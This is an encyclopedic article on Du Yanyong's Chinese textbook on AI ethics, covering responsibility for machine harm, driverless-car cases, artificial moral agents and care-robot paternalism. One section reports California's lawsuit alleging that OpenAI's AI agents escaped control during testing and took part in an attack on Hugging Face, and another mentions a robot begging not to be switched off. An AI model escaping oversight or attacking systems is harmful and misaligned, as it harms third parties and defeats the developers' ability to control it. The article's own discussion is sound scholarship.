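# Du Yanyong's Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Ethics (人工智能伦理引论)

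## The book, its author and its use in teaching

*Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (人工智能伦理引论) is a Chinese-language introduction to the moral questions raised by building and using artificial intelligence. Its author, Du Yanyong (杜严勇), is a philosopher of technology, formerly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and now a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai. Du came to the subject by studying who should be held responsible for harm done by robots, whether robots could have rights, and what limits designers should build into them.

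Searches for the book by title found no publisher's page, library record or bookseller's listing, so its date, publisher, page count and table of contents are unconfirmed. Any chapter-by-chapter account would be guesswork. Du's journal papers, which have dates and abstracts, are better evidence of Du's views, though the views defended in them may not appear in the book.

### AI ethics, robot ethics, machine ethics

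AI ethics is the study of the moral questions raised by building and using artificial intelligence. Robot ethics is the part of AI ethics that covers how people should design, use and treat robots. Machine ethics is the narrower study of how machines themselves could act morally. People who work on it often aim to create an artificial moral agent, a machine that makes moral judgements and acts on them.

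Suppose a care home buys a robot that lifts residents out of bed. Robot ethics covers whether the home should use it at all and who is responsible if a resident falls. Machine ethics covers what the robot should do when a nurse has ordered the lift and the resident refuses, at least once an engineer tries to write the answer into the control software. The home may also run a program that selects residents for extra physiotherapy. The fairness of that program is a matter for AI ethics but not robot ethics, because the program has no body.

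In practice, these fields overlap. Xie, Chen and Yang (2019), in *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突* ("How to understand the ethical conflicts of AI"), reviewed Chinese and foreign research and sorted it under four headings: the moral philosophy of AI, moral algorithms, design ethics and social ethics. Moral algorithms roughly correspond to machine ethics, and robots can come up under any of the four. The reviewers considered robots and other AI together because both make more and more decisions, and so turn from passive tools into something that acts on people's behalf. They also found traditional, cautious and optimistic attitudes among researchers, and they attribute disputes over how humans and machines should relate to the differences between these attitudes.

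By then, Chinese authors could draw on debates within China. Hou's *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* (2022) is a Japanese-language survey of AI ethics research in China from July 2017 to January 2021. It starts with the government's New Generation AI Development Plan and the ethics committee that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence set up in 2019. It then covers a dispute over whether AI can be a subject in its own right. Some researchers ask whether present systems already qualify, and others ask what dangers would follow if future ones did. The survey also covers work by scholars of Chinese thought, including the discussion around a paper by Liu Jilu on Confucian robot ethics.

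Judging by its title, Du's book belongs to AI ethics, the widest of the three fields. Finding out how much of it deals with robots would require checking a copy.

### Du's path from robots to AI

In 2017 Du was at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and had a grant for a project called 机器人伦理问题研究 ("research on problems of robot ethics"). The grant supported Du's six-page paper *机器人伦理中的道德责任问题研究* (2017), in which Du holds the people and organisations behind a robot morally responsible, and never the robot itself.

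The Journal of Dialectics of Nature, a Beijing journal on the philosophy, history and sociology of science and technology, lists Du under the School of Marxism at Shanghai Jiao Tong. "Dialectics of nature" is an old Chinese name, taken from Engels, for the philosophy of science and technology, which many Chinese universities teach in their schools of Marxism. Li Xia (2026) calls Du a Tongji professor in *只有公众“盲人摸象”式介入，才能形成AI治理闭环*, a September newspaper article introducing a book that the two of them wrote with Liu Bing. The journal still shows the Shanghai Jiao Tong affiliation next to a paper of June 2026, probably because nobody has updated the profile. The year of the move is unclear.

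Three papers in that journal give a fair idea of how the work changed. The first, from April 2022, is still about robots, specifically sex robots. Du notes that in surveys from many countries some people, though not a high share, say they would have sex with a robot. The paper then reviews the ethical objections. Critics fear that the robots turn women into objects, blur the line between consent and rape, and leave their users deceived and lonely, and some critics want a campaign against them. Du proposes building such robots as artificial moral agents, setting a minimum standard for their development and use, improving the ethical norms, and creating a system for preventing risks, but does not call for a ban.

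In January 2025 Du and Yang Jin, the first author, published a paper on ethics washing in AI, the practice of professing ethical commitments insincerely and without acting on them. They say it is marked by hypocrisy in motive and falsity in outcome. The causes they list include producers' self-interest, the information gap and the difficulty of governing AI, and they look for remedies in both moral psychology and institutions. In June 2026 Du and Lü Yujing, again the first author, published a paper on medical AI and paternalism, which means deciding for patients for their own good. They worry that such systems narrow the freedom of doctors as well as patients. They propose giving patients a real part in decisions and keeping a moderate authority for physicians, who can compensate for the machine's errors, while engineers continue to improve the technology.

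The range of technologies changed the most across these papers. They show only a partial shift in focus from the inside of the machine to the firms and hospitals around it. Part of the answer in the 2022 paper concerns the robot's design, and the two later papers are mostly about people and institutions. But the 2017 paper was already about institutions, and it already covered driverless cars, which are as much a topic of AI ethics as of robot ethics.

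### Use in teaching

Anyone looking for Du's book in course material will come across 人工智能伦理导引, which is a different book. The two titles differ only in their last two characters, and both translate as some version of "introduction to AI ethics".

The University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), in Hefei, recommends the other textbook. It is the only textbook listed under *专家推荐* ("Expert recommendations"), a page on the university's AI ethics site. The page also lists three other books, including Hans Jonas's *The Imperative of Responsibility* and the Chinese edition of Peter-Paul Verbeek's *Moralizing Technology*, and twelve papers and interviews. Three of the twelve feature Chen Xiaoping, a USTC roboticist who, according to Hou, heads the 2019 ethics committee. Several others concern value-sensitive design, a method for bringing human values into technical work from the start.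 Two deal with artificial moral agents. Du has also written on that subject, but the page lists nothing by Du.

A single list is weak evidence, and this one leans towards the university's own people. It also only recommends books, which students may never read, rather than naming set texts that a course requires and examines. The USTC page gives no course number, weekly plan or assessment, so even for 人工智能伦理导引 it shows only that the book was recommended.

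There is no documented adoption of either kind for Du's book, but this doesn't show that teachers ignore it. A search of the Chinese citation databases and the syllabuses of Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tongji, where Du has worked, could turn up evidence of adoption.

### Two other introductions, and how they age

Teachers in China can also use a translated introduction. Shanghai Jiao Tong University Press publishes Chinese editions of introductions by Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher at the University of Vienna who has sat on the European Commission's high-level expert group on AI. His *AI Ethics* (2020), a short volume in an MIT Press series for general readers, is useful to compare with Du's book because its outline is public.

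The Japanese edition, Coeckelbergh's *AIの倫理学* (2022), contains all twelve chapters. The first is titled "Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall", and the second is twenty pages on superintelligence, monsters and the AI apocalypse. The third is about the human being, and the fourth is about whether machines are "just machines". The fifth, which starts on page 63, is the first to explain the technology, and the sixth is about data. The seventh covers privacy and other familiar worries, the eighth covers machines that cannot bear responsibility and decisions that nobody can explain, and the ninth covers bias and the meaning of life. The next two are about policy, and the last is about climate and priorities, illustrated with Elon Musk's car in space. The book covers responsibility, moral status, privacy and fairness, which are all subjects of Du's papers or close to them.

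Maruzen, which published the Japanese translation of Coeckelbergh's book by six translators, added a reading guide for Japanese readers. The addition points to a weakness of translated introductions, which lack local literature and law that somebody then has to supply. An author writing in Chinese for Chinese students can include both from the start, and that is the best reason for a course to use a book like Du's as well as Coeckelbergh's. Whether Du does so still needs to be checked against a copy of the book.

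Bartneck, Lütge and colleagues' *An Introduction to Ethics in Robotics and AI* (2020) looks closer in scope to Du's book, since its title names both robotics and AI. Springer released the electronic edition on 11 August 2020. Sean Welsh, one of its four authors, was a software engineer before starting doctoral research in AI and robot ethics, and has also written a monograph on machine ethics.

Both of these books came out more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so neither could cover the public's daily use of language models or the laws that governments have since passed with such models in mind. In Coeckelbergh's book, the chapters most likely to become outdated are the fifth, on the technology, and the two on policy. A chapter on whether a machine can bear responsibility will stay relevant longer because the question does not depend on which machine is current,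 and a teacher can replace the old examples without changing the argument. Judging how well Du's book has aged would first require finding out when it was published.

### AI伦理十日谈

Shandong Science and Technology Press published Du's newest book, *AI伦理十日谈*, in June 2026 at 69 yuan. Du wrote it with Li Xia and Liu Bing. The title means roughly "Ten days of talk on AI ethics", and 十日谈 is also the Chinese name of Boccaccio's *Decameron*. It is a popular book in dialogue form, which they intended for general readers and kept separate from their academic writing.

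According to Li, a professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong's institute for the history of science and scientific culture, Liu, a professor at Tsinghua University, telephoned in early December 2025 to propose that the two of them and Du write a small book of conversations. They drew up an outline and met in a hotel in Shanghai's Minhang district with their editor, Chen Xin, and several doctoral students. They finished the book by the Spring Festival in mid-February 2026. Li wrote a second account for the People's Daily, which the Chinese military's news site, 中国军网, reposted in December 2026 as *AI时代，公众的参与度越高，越有可能引导技术向善*. According to that account, Liu suggested starting from ordinary people's daily lives, Du and Li warmly agreed, and the group discussed one theme a day.

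There are ten themes, of which Li's two articles name eight:

- the boundaries of intelligence
- driverless cars
- care robots for old people
- partner robots
- privacy
- education
- medicine
- war

Li chose themes that nobody should be able to dismiss as irrelevant. Driverless cars, for example, may hit people who never buy one. On care robots, Li reports that China had 323.38 million people aged 60 or over at the end of 2025, 23.0% of the population, and doubts that traditional care can cope. Partner robots are included because Li expects a large market for them and wants readers to think about how they would affect the family. The privacy theme concerns whether people already live in a "post-privacy era".

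The choice of themes supports an argument about governance that Li makes in both articles under Li's own name. Li expects AI to have unforeseen consequences however careful people are. Ethical rules tend to arrive late, and even mature rules often fail in practice. Li says this is because governments, manufacturers and designers push the rules from the top of the chain while the public at the bottom has no part in them. Traffic lights work because countless road users obey them, and Li wants the same for AI. Under this approach, called distributed ethical governance, everyone in the chain, from the designer to the consumer and even the bystander, takes on a share of ethical oversight as their own duty.

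Li also makes an argument from knowledge, based on the story of the blind men and the elephant. Li reads the story, usually told as a warning against partial views, as a description of how anyone gets to know a new thing. Each person feels one part, somebody combines the reports, and the process repeats with a better picture. Li argues that no single genius could foresee everything AI will do, so the more people who take part, the better. In the People's Daily text, as carried by 中国军网, the practical gains include users noticing faults that the developers missed, and some check on companies that use customer data to charge loyal customers more or use chatbots to play on people's feelings. Li concedes that the risk will not fall to zero.

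The argument is attractive, but it rests on analogies, and Li's articles give no example of a product that users made safer in this way. The traffic light is also a doubtful model, because every driver can see whether it is red, while a shopper who pays more than the next customer usually cannot tell. The public can respond to unequal pricing only if a regulator or the company discloses it, which puts the burden back on them. Li also does not explain who would combine the blind men's reports.

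Li grants that the older approach, which focuses on developers and manufacturers, makes it clear whom to hold responsible when something goes wrong, but thinks it breaks down with complex products. Spreading oversight over everybody can also make it even harder to find who is responsible. Du had described this problem nine years earlier, in the 2017 paper, which calls it "organised irresponsibility" and asks for definite duties for designers, manufacturers, users and government bodies, with concrete mechanisms to enforce them. Li's scheme can meet that demand only if it specifies what a consumer or a bystander has to do, and what follows if they don't.

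## Who is responsible when a machine causes harm

To hold a person morally responsible for a harm is to consider it fair to blame them or demand an explanation. Matthias's 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, which gave a much-debated problem its name, sets out conditions for this. The person must have known the relevant facts, been able to decide freely, and been able to act differently. A driver who runs a red light while reading a message meets these conditions, but one whose well-kept brakes fail without warning does not.

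Legal liability is a duty, enforceable by a court, to pay compensation or accept punishment. It often goes together with moral responsibility, but in many countries a manufacturer has to pay for the harm a defective product does even if nobody at the company was careless. In some countries, a passer-by who lets a stranger drown breaks no law. Du writes about moral responsibility but cites legal scholars in support, so the difference between the two will matter.

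According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), accounts of responsibility usually describe human agents whose actions have clear, direct consequences. Technology makes responsibility harder to assign because it affects what people decide and how they decide it.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias argues that the operating manual of an ordinary machine divides responsibility between maker and user. The manual describes what the machine will do, and a user who relies on that description takes over control of the machine and responsibility for the results. Someone who burns down their house with a candle that worked normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

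A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it keeps changing its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines an office lift that learns the building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted how the lift would behave there. If the software is a neural network, nobody can read what it has learned, and engineers can only test it and watch. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be fairly held responsible. Society can either stop using these machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

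But the same paper suggests a reply, since Matthias says there that a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors. A manufacturer who knows this can predict that the lift will strand somebody, even if not whom, and can limit what the lift tries. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. The lack of a safer system is hard to believe in the case of lifts, since one that doesn't learn would only be slower. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, goes further and denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap at all.

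### Du's argument

The case for human responsibility that Du (2017), in *On the Moral Responsibility in Robot Ethics*, makes has three steps:

1. Robots are becoming more autonomous and better at learning, but this does not mean that they can bear moral responsibility independently.
2. The people and organisations connected with the technology should bear it instead.
3. To avoid organised irresponsibility, designers, producers, users, government bodies and other organisations each need definite duties, with mechanisms to enforce them.

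In a responsibility gap, nobody had enough control to be at fault. This differs from organised irresponsibility, a phrase associated with the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, in which several people could have prevented the harm but divided the work so that each can blame somebody else. Giving people definite duties is a good remedy for organised irresponsibility, but it closes the responsibility gap only if it is fair to make them answer for a machine whose behaviour they couldn't predict in detail. The best reason to think it fair is that they knew the machine would make mistakes and released it anyway.

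Du moves from the claim that a robot cannot bear responsibility independently to the conclusion that it bears none. This inference is weak, because a robot might still share responsibility with people. Du could support it by saying that it only makes sense to assign responsibility to a party that can answer for what it did, by explaining itself, making amends, or changing because it accepts that it did wrong. Engineers can retrain a robot after a crash so that it behaves differently, but the engineers still answer for the crash.

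Du also cites legal scholarship on driverless cars, reporting that most scholars would hold the producer, seller and user responsible, but not the car. Du takes this as proof that the division of moral responsibility is reasonable. That conclusion is too strong, because a lawyer may want the producer to pay because it has money and insurance, whether or not it deserves blame. The legal scholars' list also includes sellers, whom Du's own list does not name, and leaves out designers and government bodies. Luo and Mei (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Function Without High-Order Moral Algorithms?*, describe a dispute among legal scholars over whether an AI could itself bear criminal responsibility for a traffic accident. The legal work is better evidence that a society can divide the duties without treating the car as one of the parties.

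### A driverless car hits a pedestrian

Suppose a company sells a fully driverless car and keeps improving its software with recordings from cars already on the road. In nearly all the recordings, people standing at the kerb wait for the traffic to pass, so the software learns not to slow down for them. One evening a car carrying its owner drives past a street market at normal speed. A man steps out between two stalls, and the car hits him. Du's list of parties can be applied to this case, although the shares of responsibility suggested here are not Du's.

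The producer has the largest share of responsibility. It decided to release the software, chose where to test it, and receives reports of near misses from every car it has sold. Luo and Mei argue that responsibility shifts from the user to the producer as cars get smarter. They call responsibility for driverless cars "pre-determined", because the producer's duty to control risk begins before the car reaches the road. Responsibility is harder to assign if the company passed every test the regulator required and none of them included a street market. The company would then have a legal defence in some countries, but its moral defence would be weak, because street markets are common and a careful company would have thought of them.

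The designers' share of the responsibility is much harder to divide. An engineer who noticed that the recordings contained few markets and kept quiet deserves some blame. But nobody wrote a rule telling the car to ignore people at the kerb, and perhaps a hundred engineers each worked on a small part of the system. Coeckelbergh calls this the problem of many hands. The drivers in the recordings also helped cause the accident, since the car learned from their journeys, but they had no way of knowing this and bear no responsibility.

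According to Luo and Mei, a user who cannot drive the car mainly has to carry out daily checks and stop it when there is a risk. An owner who did both is not responsible for the accident. The public may disagree. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments in which 2,668 participants judged accidents where a vehicle injured a pedestrian. The person inside was the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi, or a passenger in an ordinary taxi, and none of them had direct control. Participants from both China and South Korea held the people in driverless vehicles more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger, but not because they thought those people had more control. This is evidence of whom people are likely to blame, though that person may not deserve it. It supports Du's demand for clear duties, because without them the owner may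 take blame that the company deserves.

Government bodies decide whether driverless cars may use the road, and they can later withdraw permission. Lansing (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* that in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways after a series of traffic violations. In the market case, a regulator would share responsibility if it had read reports of near misses beside other markets and done nothing. The city might too, if it had allowed stalls along a busy road without a barrier.

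Luo and Mei would give the state a larger role by having it impose one rule for unavoidable collisions on all driverless cars. The rule would start from an equal right to life, then favour people who obey traffic law, then minimise harm, and finally keep the car on its course. They say a supplier who programs what the public has agreed on did not decide it, and so carries no "original sin". That is fair to the programmers, but it may be hard to find anyone who will answer for the results of a rule that belongs to everybody. Their rule would not settle the market case, because the company's failure came earlier, when it released a car that didn't slow down.

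Du's "other organisations" could include an insurer, a standards body or a firm that prepared the recordings. Each organisation's share of responsibility depends on what it promised to check. Organised irresponsibility starts when no contract or regulation specifies who checks what, because each organisation can then claim that somebody else was checking.

### Should the machine have a share?

Du's paper is older than the three rival accounts considered here, so the replies to them are inferred from its argument, and Du may not endorse them.

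*On the Ethical Responsibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), from Shanghai University's philosophy department, is the rival account closest to Du's in its practical result. It rejects both the view that intelligent machines are simply humanity's slaves and the tendency in machine ethics to make them moral agents in their own right. Its hybrid approach extends the moral agent to include other people and nonhuman things, and assigns responsibility to all the parties connected with the machine. On one reading, the company, its engineers and the car would together form the agent that hit the man at the market.

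This avoids having to find a single culprit. But an extended agent cannot pay compensation or apologise, so somebody has to divide the responsibility again. In *Technological Delegation and Moral Responsibility in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the same journal as Du's paper, Qu (2025) assigns responsibility to humans and machines jointly, then divides it among individual actors according to their actions and roles.

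Du could reply that including the machine either makes no difference, because people and organisations still bear all of the responsibility, or leaves some of it with the machine, in which case nobody answers for that part. A group can do wrong even when no member did anything seriously wrong, as a defender of the hybrid might point out, but Du's list already includes companies and government bodies, which can act as groups and also pay compensation.

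Luo and Li (2026), in *The Possibility of Responsibility Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, give machines a larger role. They think AI starts as a tool that carries its designers' moral choices, becomes a partner in moral decisions as it grows more general, and could end up as a "quasi-subject" that neither its original program nor human will fully controls. They cite Hangzhou's City Brain, which adjusts traffic lights in response to live traffic data, as an early sign of this last stage, but concede that present systems are still fundamentally different from real moral subjects. They see responsibility as emerging from a network of designers, users, technical systems and social surroundings.

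*Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Ethics* is most persuasive about machines that are still tools. According to the book, Tesla has responded to accident investigations by stressing that its Autopilot system is only level 2, which means the driver must supervise it constantly. But the name encourages drivers to trust the system, and people who use such systems for long periods become less alert. The company can therefore blame the driver, who can blame the company for the name. This is organised irresponsibility, and a regulator could deal with it by controlling what companies call their products, without deciding whether a car is any kind of subject.

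Du could also reply that influencing people's conduct is different from answering for it. A speed bump makes drivers slow down, and nobody holds it responsible if it damages an ambulance. The City Brain is far more complicated, but officials choose what it should optimise and can change it. Luo and Li's own proposals also depend on people: designers who assess moral effects, users who report faults, lawmakers who define each party's responsibility, and auditors who inspect the systems. The reply is weaker against their prediction that superintelligent systems could create a moral order led by machines, because people might then be unable to enforce Du's mechanisms. It is unclear, though, what people would gain by calling such a system responsible if they couldn't make it meet any obligations.

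In *The Mechanism of Responsibility Generation and the Logic of Ethical Governance*, Cheng and Zhang (2025) agree with Du that responsibility has to rest with humans, but differ with him over how it arises. Drawing on phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, they say that people first perceive a robot as something that acts, then work out who and what lies behind its behaviour, and finally feel called on to respond. A robot that begs people not to switch it off can make them feel guilty even though it has no fear. Cheng and Zhang warn that such feelings can lead people to blame the machine, and that legal personhood for robots could become a "smokescreen" for manufacturers. They add that taking a faulty car out of service achieves little if nobody holds its maker accountable.

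Cheng and Zhang improve on Du in one respect, by saying more about what should happen before an accident. Developers should anticipate harm, question their own assumptions, listen to the people affected and change the product in response. But if responsibility arises from a human response, it is hard to see how it arises when nobody notices the harm. Suppose the car is slightly slower to brake for people in wheelchairs. Nobody feels called on to act until somebody compares the injury figures. Du could say that the producer had a duty to compare them from the day it sold the first car. Cheng and Zhang could say that the duty to anticipate harm covers this case too, but then that duty comes from the producer's role and exists before anyone responds to the machine.

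### California's suit against OpenAI

California is trying to hold a developer responsible for the actions of its AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. On 16 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. It accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance.

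Wells (2026), in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta as saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." The legal argument relies on foreseeability. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that the state alleges OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. If the state can prove this, the unpredictability that worried Matthias is a poor excuse, because OpenAI could have expected this kind of attack without knowing its target or date.

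OpenAI told CNBC that it had published a detailed technical report and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. OpenAI is no less responsible for its own tests because other labs have problems too, but those problems suggest that governments, also on Du's list, should have set rules for such tests earlier. Responsibility is easier to assign here than in the market accident because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and was supposed to be watching them, with no seller or car owner in between.

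## Whether machines can be moral agents or have rights

A moral agent can do right or wrong, and a moral patient is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both. A newborn baby is only a patient, because it has no duties but it is wrong to hurt it. Whether a machine can act morally is therefore a separate question from whether it has moral status, meaning that its treatment matters for its own sake. According to Inohara's 2022 survey of the debate, *ロボットの道徳的地位をめぐる近年の議論*, researchers started with agency, asking whether people could hold a robot responsible, and only later asked whether people owe robots any consideration.

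Du holds that responsibility for what robots do lies with people and organisations, but this doesn't settle whether machines can be moral agents or have rights. A machine might follow moral rules without being answerable for breaking them, and it might have moral status, as a baby does, without being answerable for anything.

### What counts as an artificial moral agent

Yang Tongjin (2020), in *道德关怀范围的持续扩展* ("The continuing expansion of moral concern"), takes from the American philosopher Paul Taylor a demanding definition of a moral agent as one that can tell right from wrong, weigh moral reasons, make decisions based on them, carry out those decisions, and answer to others for failing to. Some Chinese authors think machines fall well short of this. Hou reports that Liu Yong'an denies that present AI is a moral agent because it lacks conscious experience, and that Duan Weiwen calls it a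 "pseudo-subject" because it only imitates what a subject does.

Engineers can work with a weaker definition of agency. Ho (2020), in *Reflection on the Moral Anthropomorphism of Robots*, points out that people ask about robot agency because they want to know when a robot can work unsupervised. For that purpose, it is enough that the robot does nothing wrong, regardless of what happens inside it.

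Yang describes philosopher James Moor's scale of ethical agents, which covers both definitions. The lowest level is machines whose work merely has ethical consequences, and the next is machines that are safe and reliable by design. An "explicit" ethical agent has moral principles in its software and reasons from them. A "full" ethical agent makes its own moral judgements, which most people think requires consciousness, intentions and free will. The artificial moral agents that Du wants designers to build are best understood as explicit agents.

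### Four routes to ethical design

In a paper on the ethical design of robots, Du distinguishes four theoretical approaches: top-down rules, bottom-up learning, a hybrid of the two, and a relational approach. This example, which is not Du's, shows how they differ. A robot in a care home brings an elderly woman her blood-pressure tablet. She is clear-headed and refuses it because it makes her dizzy. The robot could accept her answer, ask again, call a nurse, or hide the tablet in her pudding.

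In the top-down approach, designers choose moral rules and write them into the software. One rule might be that a competent adult's refusal always stands. Anyone can read such a rule and object to it, but the robot still needs some other way to judge whether the woman is competent. Rules can also conflict. Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm through inaction. Forcing the woman to take the tablet might injure her, but leaving her without it might let her come to harm. The philosopher Liu Jilu, whose work Hou summarises, warns that a robot following Asimov's law could freeze when every option hurts somebody.

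Liu proposes three Confucian rules instead. A robot must first fulfil its assigned role. It must not do what people would most dislike if it has another option. Where these two rules allow, it should help people who are trying to become better, and it must refuse to help with anything wicked. In the care home, much depends on the first rule, so whoever defines the robot's role makes the moral decision. If the role is to make sure that residents take their medicine, the rule favours pressing the woman. If the role is to offer the medicine, the robot has done its job once she says no.

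Hou also reports two Chinese criticisms of Liu. Wu Tongli objects that Confucian virtues depend on the situation and on a person's place in a community, and that Liu reduces them to a list of instructions. Fang Xudong thinks that putting the role first could make a robot morally indifferent, and contrasts this with the passage in the *Mencius* where anyone who sees a child about to fall into a well feels alarm and pity. A medicine robot would be indifferent in this way if it rolled past a resident lying on the floor because falls were not its job.

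In the bottom-up approach, the robot learns from examples or feedback. The care home might supply records of several thousand refusals and what the nurses did about each. The robot could learn distinctions that nobody thought to write down, such as the difference between a resident who is frightened and one who has made up her mind. But it would learn bad habits just as easily. If short-staffed nurses often hid tablets in food, the robot would learn to do so too, and its engineers might not find out until a relative complained.

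A hybrid combines fixed rules with learning. The home could forbid force and concealment outright, and let the robot learn from experience when to ask again and when to call a nurse. A similar approach is now used for language models. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) introduces a document that Anthropic uses to train its general-access Claude models. The document replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which here means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Since the document is training material, the model has to learn even the firm rules. For some of its rules, the care home has a cruder but more dependable option, which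 is to build a robot that is unable to break them, such as one that cannot open the pudding.

The relational approach starts from the relationship between the robot and the people around it. One resident may have asked the robot months ago to keep nagging her about her tablets, while her neighbour barely tolerates having it in the room. The first resident could welcome a second reminder that her neighbour would find intrusive. This approach reflects how people treat each other, but the resident who is fondest of the robot is also the easiest for it to persuade. A designer who relies on the relationship therefore needs to limit how the robot may use it.

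### Testing the result

A machine passes the ordinary Turing test if people who converse with it cannot tell that it is a machine. Colin Allen and two colleagues suggested a moral version in 2000. As Ho describes it, testers check whether a robot does what people consider right and avoids what they consider wrong, regardless of whether it understands why. For example, a household robot going to the supermarket should not shove people aside on the way, and it should pay before it leaves.

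Researchers have tried to make the idea more exact. *Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* (2021) takes its criteria from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development, in which people's moral reasoning passes through stages as they grow up, and tests them on Korean children aged about ten. Testers can then use the stages as a scale for rating a machine, instead of simply passing or failing it.

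Du prefers verification, which Arnold and Scheutz (2016) propose in *Against the moral Turing test*. They consider a moral Turing test insufficient for judging an autonomous system. They want designers to make the system's behaviour transparent and to have it explicitly represent how it uses norms to make decisions. An inspector at the care home could then find the norm about refusals, see what the robot took as evidence that the woman was competent, and check whether it applied the norm to her.

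The case of the hidden tablet shows why verification is better than a moral Turing test. A robot that copied the short-staffed nurses might pass the test because this fault would make it hard to tell from a person. Testers can also try only a limited number of situations, and good answers in those reveal little about what the robot will do in a new one. Verification also leaves a record, which helps to establish after an accident who chose the norm and who failed to check it.

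Inspectors can verify written rules much more easily than whatever a neural network has learned from several thousand refusals, so anyone who insists on verification has to give up much of the bottom-up route or confine it to decisions where mistakes do little harm. Verification shows that the machine does what its designers intended, but a robot can follow a bad norm perfectly, so somebody still has to decide whether the designers intended the right thing.

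### Should a robot do whatever a good nurse would do?

The moral Turing test and many of the design routes use human conduct as the standard. Ho calls the assumption behind this "moral anthropomorphism", the view that the moral rules that apply to people apply equally to robots, and argues that it is false in cases of paternalism. Ho's argument concerns robots that are not persons, meaning robots without desires, feelings, self-awareness or plans for their own future.

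One of Ho's examples is a boy with bad tooth decay who refuses to sit in the dentist's chair. His father may hold him down, but a classmate's mother may not, even though the benefit to the boy and the violation of his wishes would be the same. The father's relationship to his son gives him an extra reason. Ho thinks all human beings have a much weaker reason of this kind towards one another. He draws on the British philosopher P. F. Strawson, who observed that people expect some goodwill even from strangers and react with gratitude or resentment to how others regard them. Someone who drops a pile of books outside a library and sees everybody walk past feels let down, though nobody had a duty to stop.

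This shared relationship gives people some licence to interfere. If a man sobbing on a park bench tells a passer-by to go away, Ho thinks she may stay a little longer and try again, because her persistence expresses real concern. A robot could call a helpline or the man's family, but it should not stay and keep comforting him, because there is no concern behind what it does. Ho concludes that robots should ship with paternalistic behaviour switched off, and that owners should decide whether to turn it on and when to turn it off.

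So a nurse may plead with the woman a second time about her tablet, but a robot may not. Ho makes an exception for machines with a special function, because someone who buys a care robot, for example, has tacitly accepted its interference within that function. But the care home bought this robot, not the woman. If tacit consent justifies the interference, it has to come from her, and the home could perhaps ask for it when she moves in.

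The paper concedes that Ho's reason carries little weight. When a life is at stake, saving it may justify interference by a robot as much as by a person, though Ho still thinks a person is better suited to do it. One could also reply that a person can express goodwill through a machine. A nurse who is busy with an emergency and sends the robot to ask again is concerned about the woman, much as someone who writes a letter is concerned about its reader. Ho could answer that the nurse doesn't know what the woman has just said, and that a robot that decides by itself to persist isn't passing on anyone's message.

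Ho takes a second strand of the argument from the film *I, Robot*. A robot disobeys a detective by rescuing him from a sinking car instead of saving a twelve-year-old girl, because it estimates his chance of survival at 45% and hers at 11%. He hates robots from then on. Ho doesn't think the robot chose wrongly, but says that the detective's resentment has no proper object, since the robot meant him neither good nor ill, and that this can make the interference harder to bear. However, Du's account of responsibility suggests that the detective can resent the people who designed the robot to choose by the odds of survival, and that the woman in the care home can complain to the manager.

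Ho's objection is a stronger argument against the moral Turing test than against verification. A robot that behaved exactly like an excellent nurse would pass the test but, if Ho is right, would still be too pushy. An inspector, however, can check whether a robot meets a stricter norm as easily as whether it meets a human one. Du's later work also moves closer to Ho's view. Lü and Du accept that medical AI may have a legitimate role in managing data and supporting decisions, but warn that its paternalism can undermine the patient's good, which is supposed to justify that paternalism.

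### Sex robots as moral agents

In the 2022 paper *The Ethical Debates About Sex Robots and Its Reflections*, Du applies the idea of an artificial moral agent to sex robots, a harder case.

The objectification argument reviewed there is that a machine shaped like a woman, always available and with no wishes of its own, teaches its user to see women the same way. Yang Tongjin reports that the British scholar Kathleen Richardson extends this worry to children, and also expects the robots to erode users' empathy for their partners and encourage the sex trade. Studies of users could support or refute these predictions about behaviour.

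Eskens (2017), in *Is Sex With Robots Rape?*, starts from the common view that sex is permissible only with valid consent, which is why sex with animals, children or unconscious people is wrong. Robots can't consent either, so the same principle seems to forbid sex with them, yet most people don't think of it as rape. One possible answer is that consent protects only beings with moral status, meaning those that others can wrong. If robots lack that status, using them without consent does not wrong them, and any wrong must lie in what the practice does to people.

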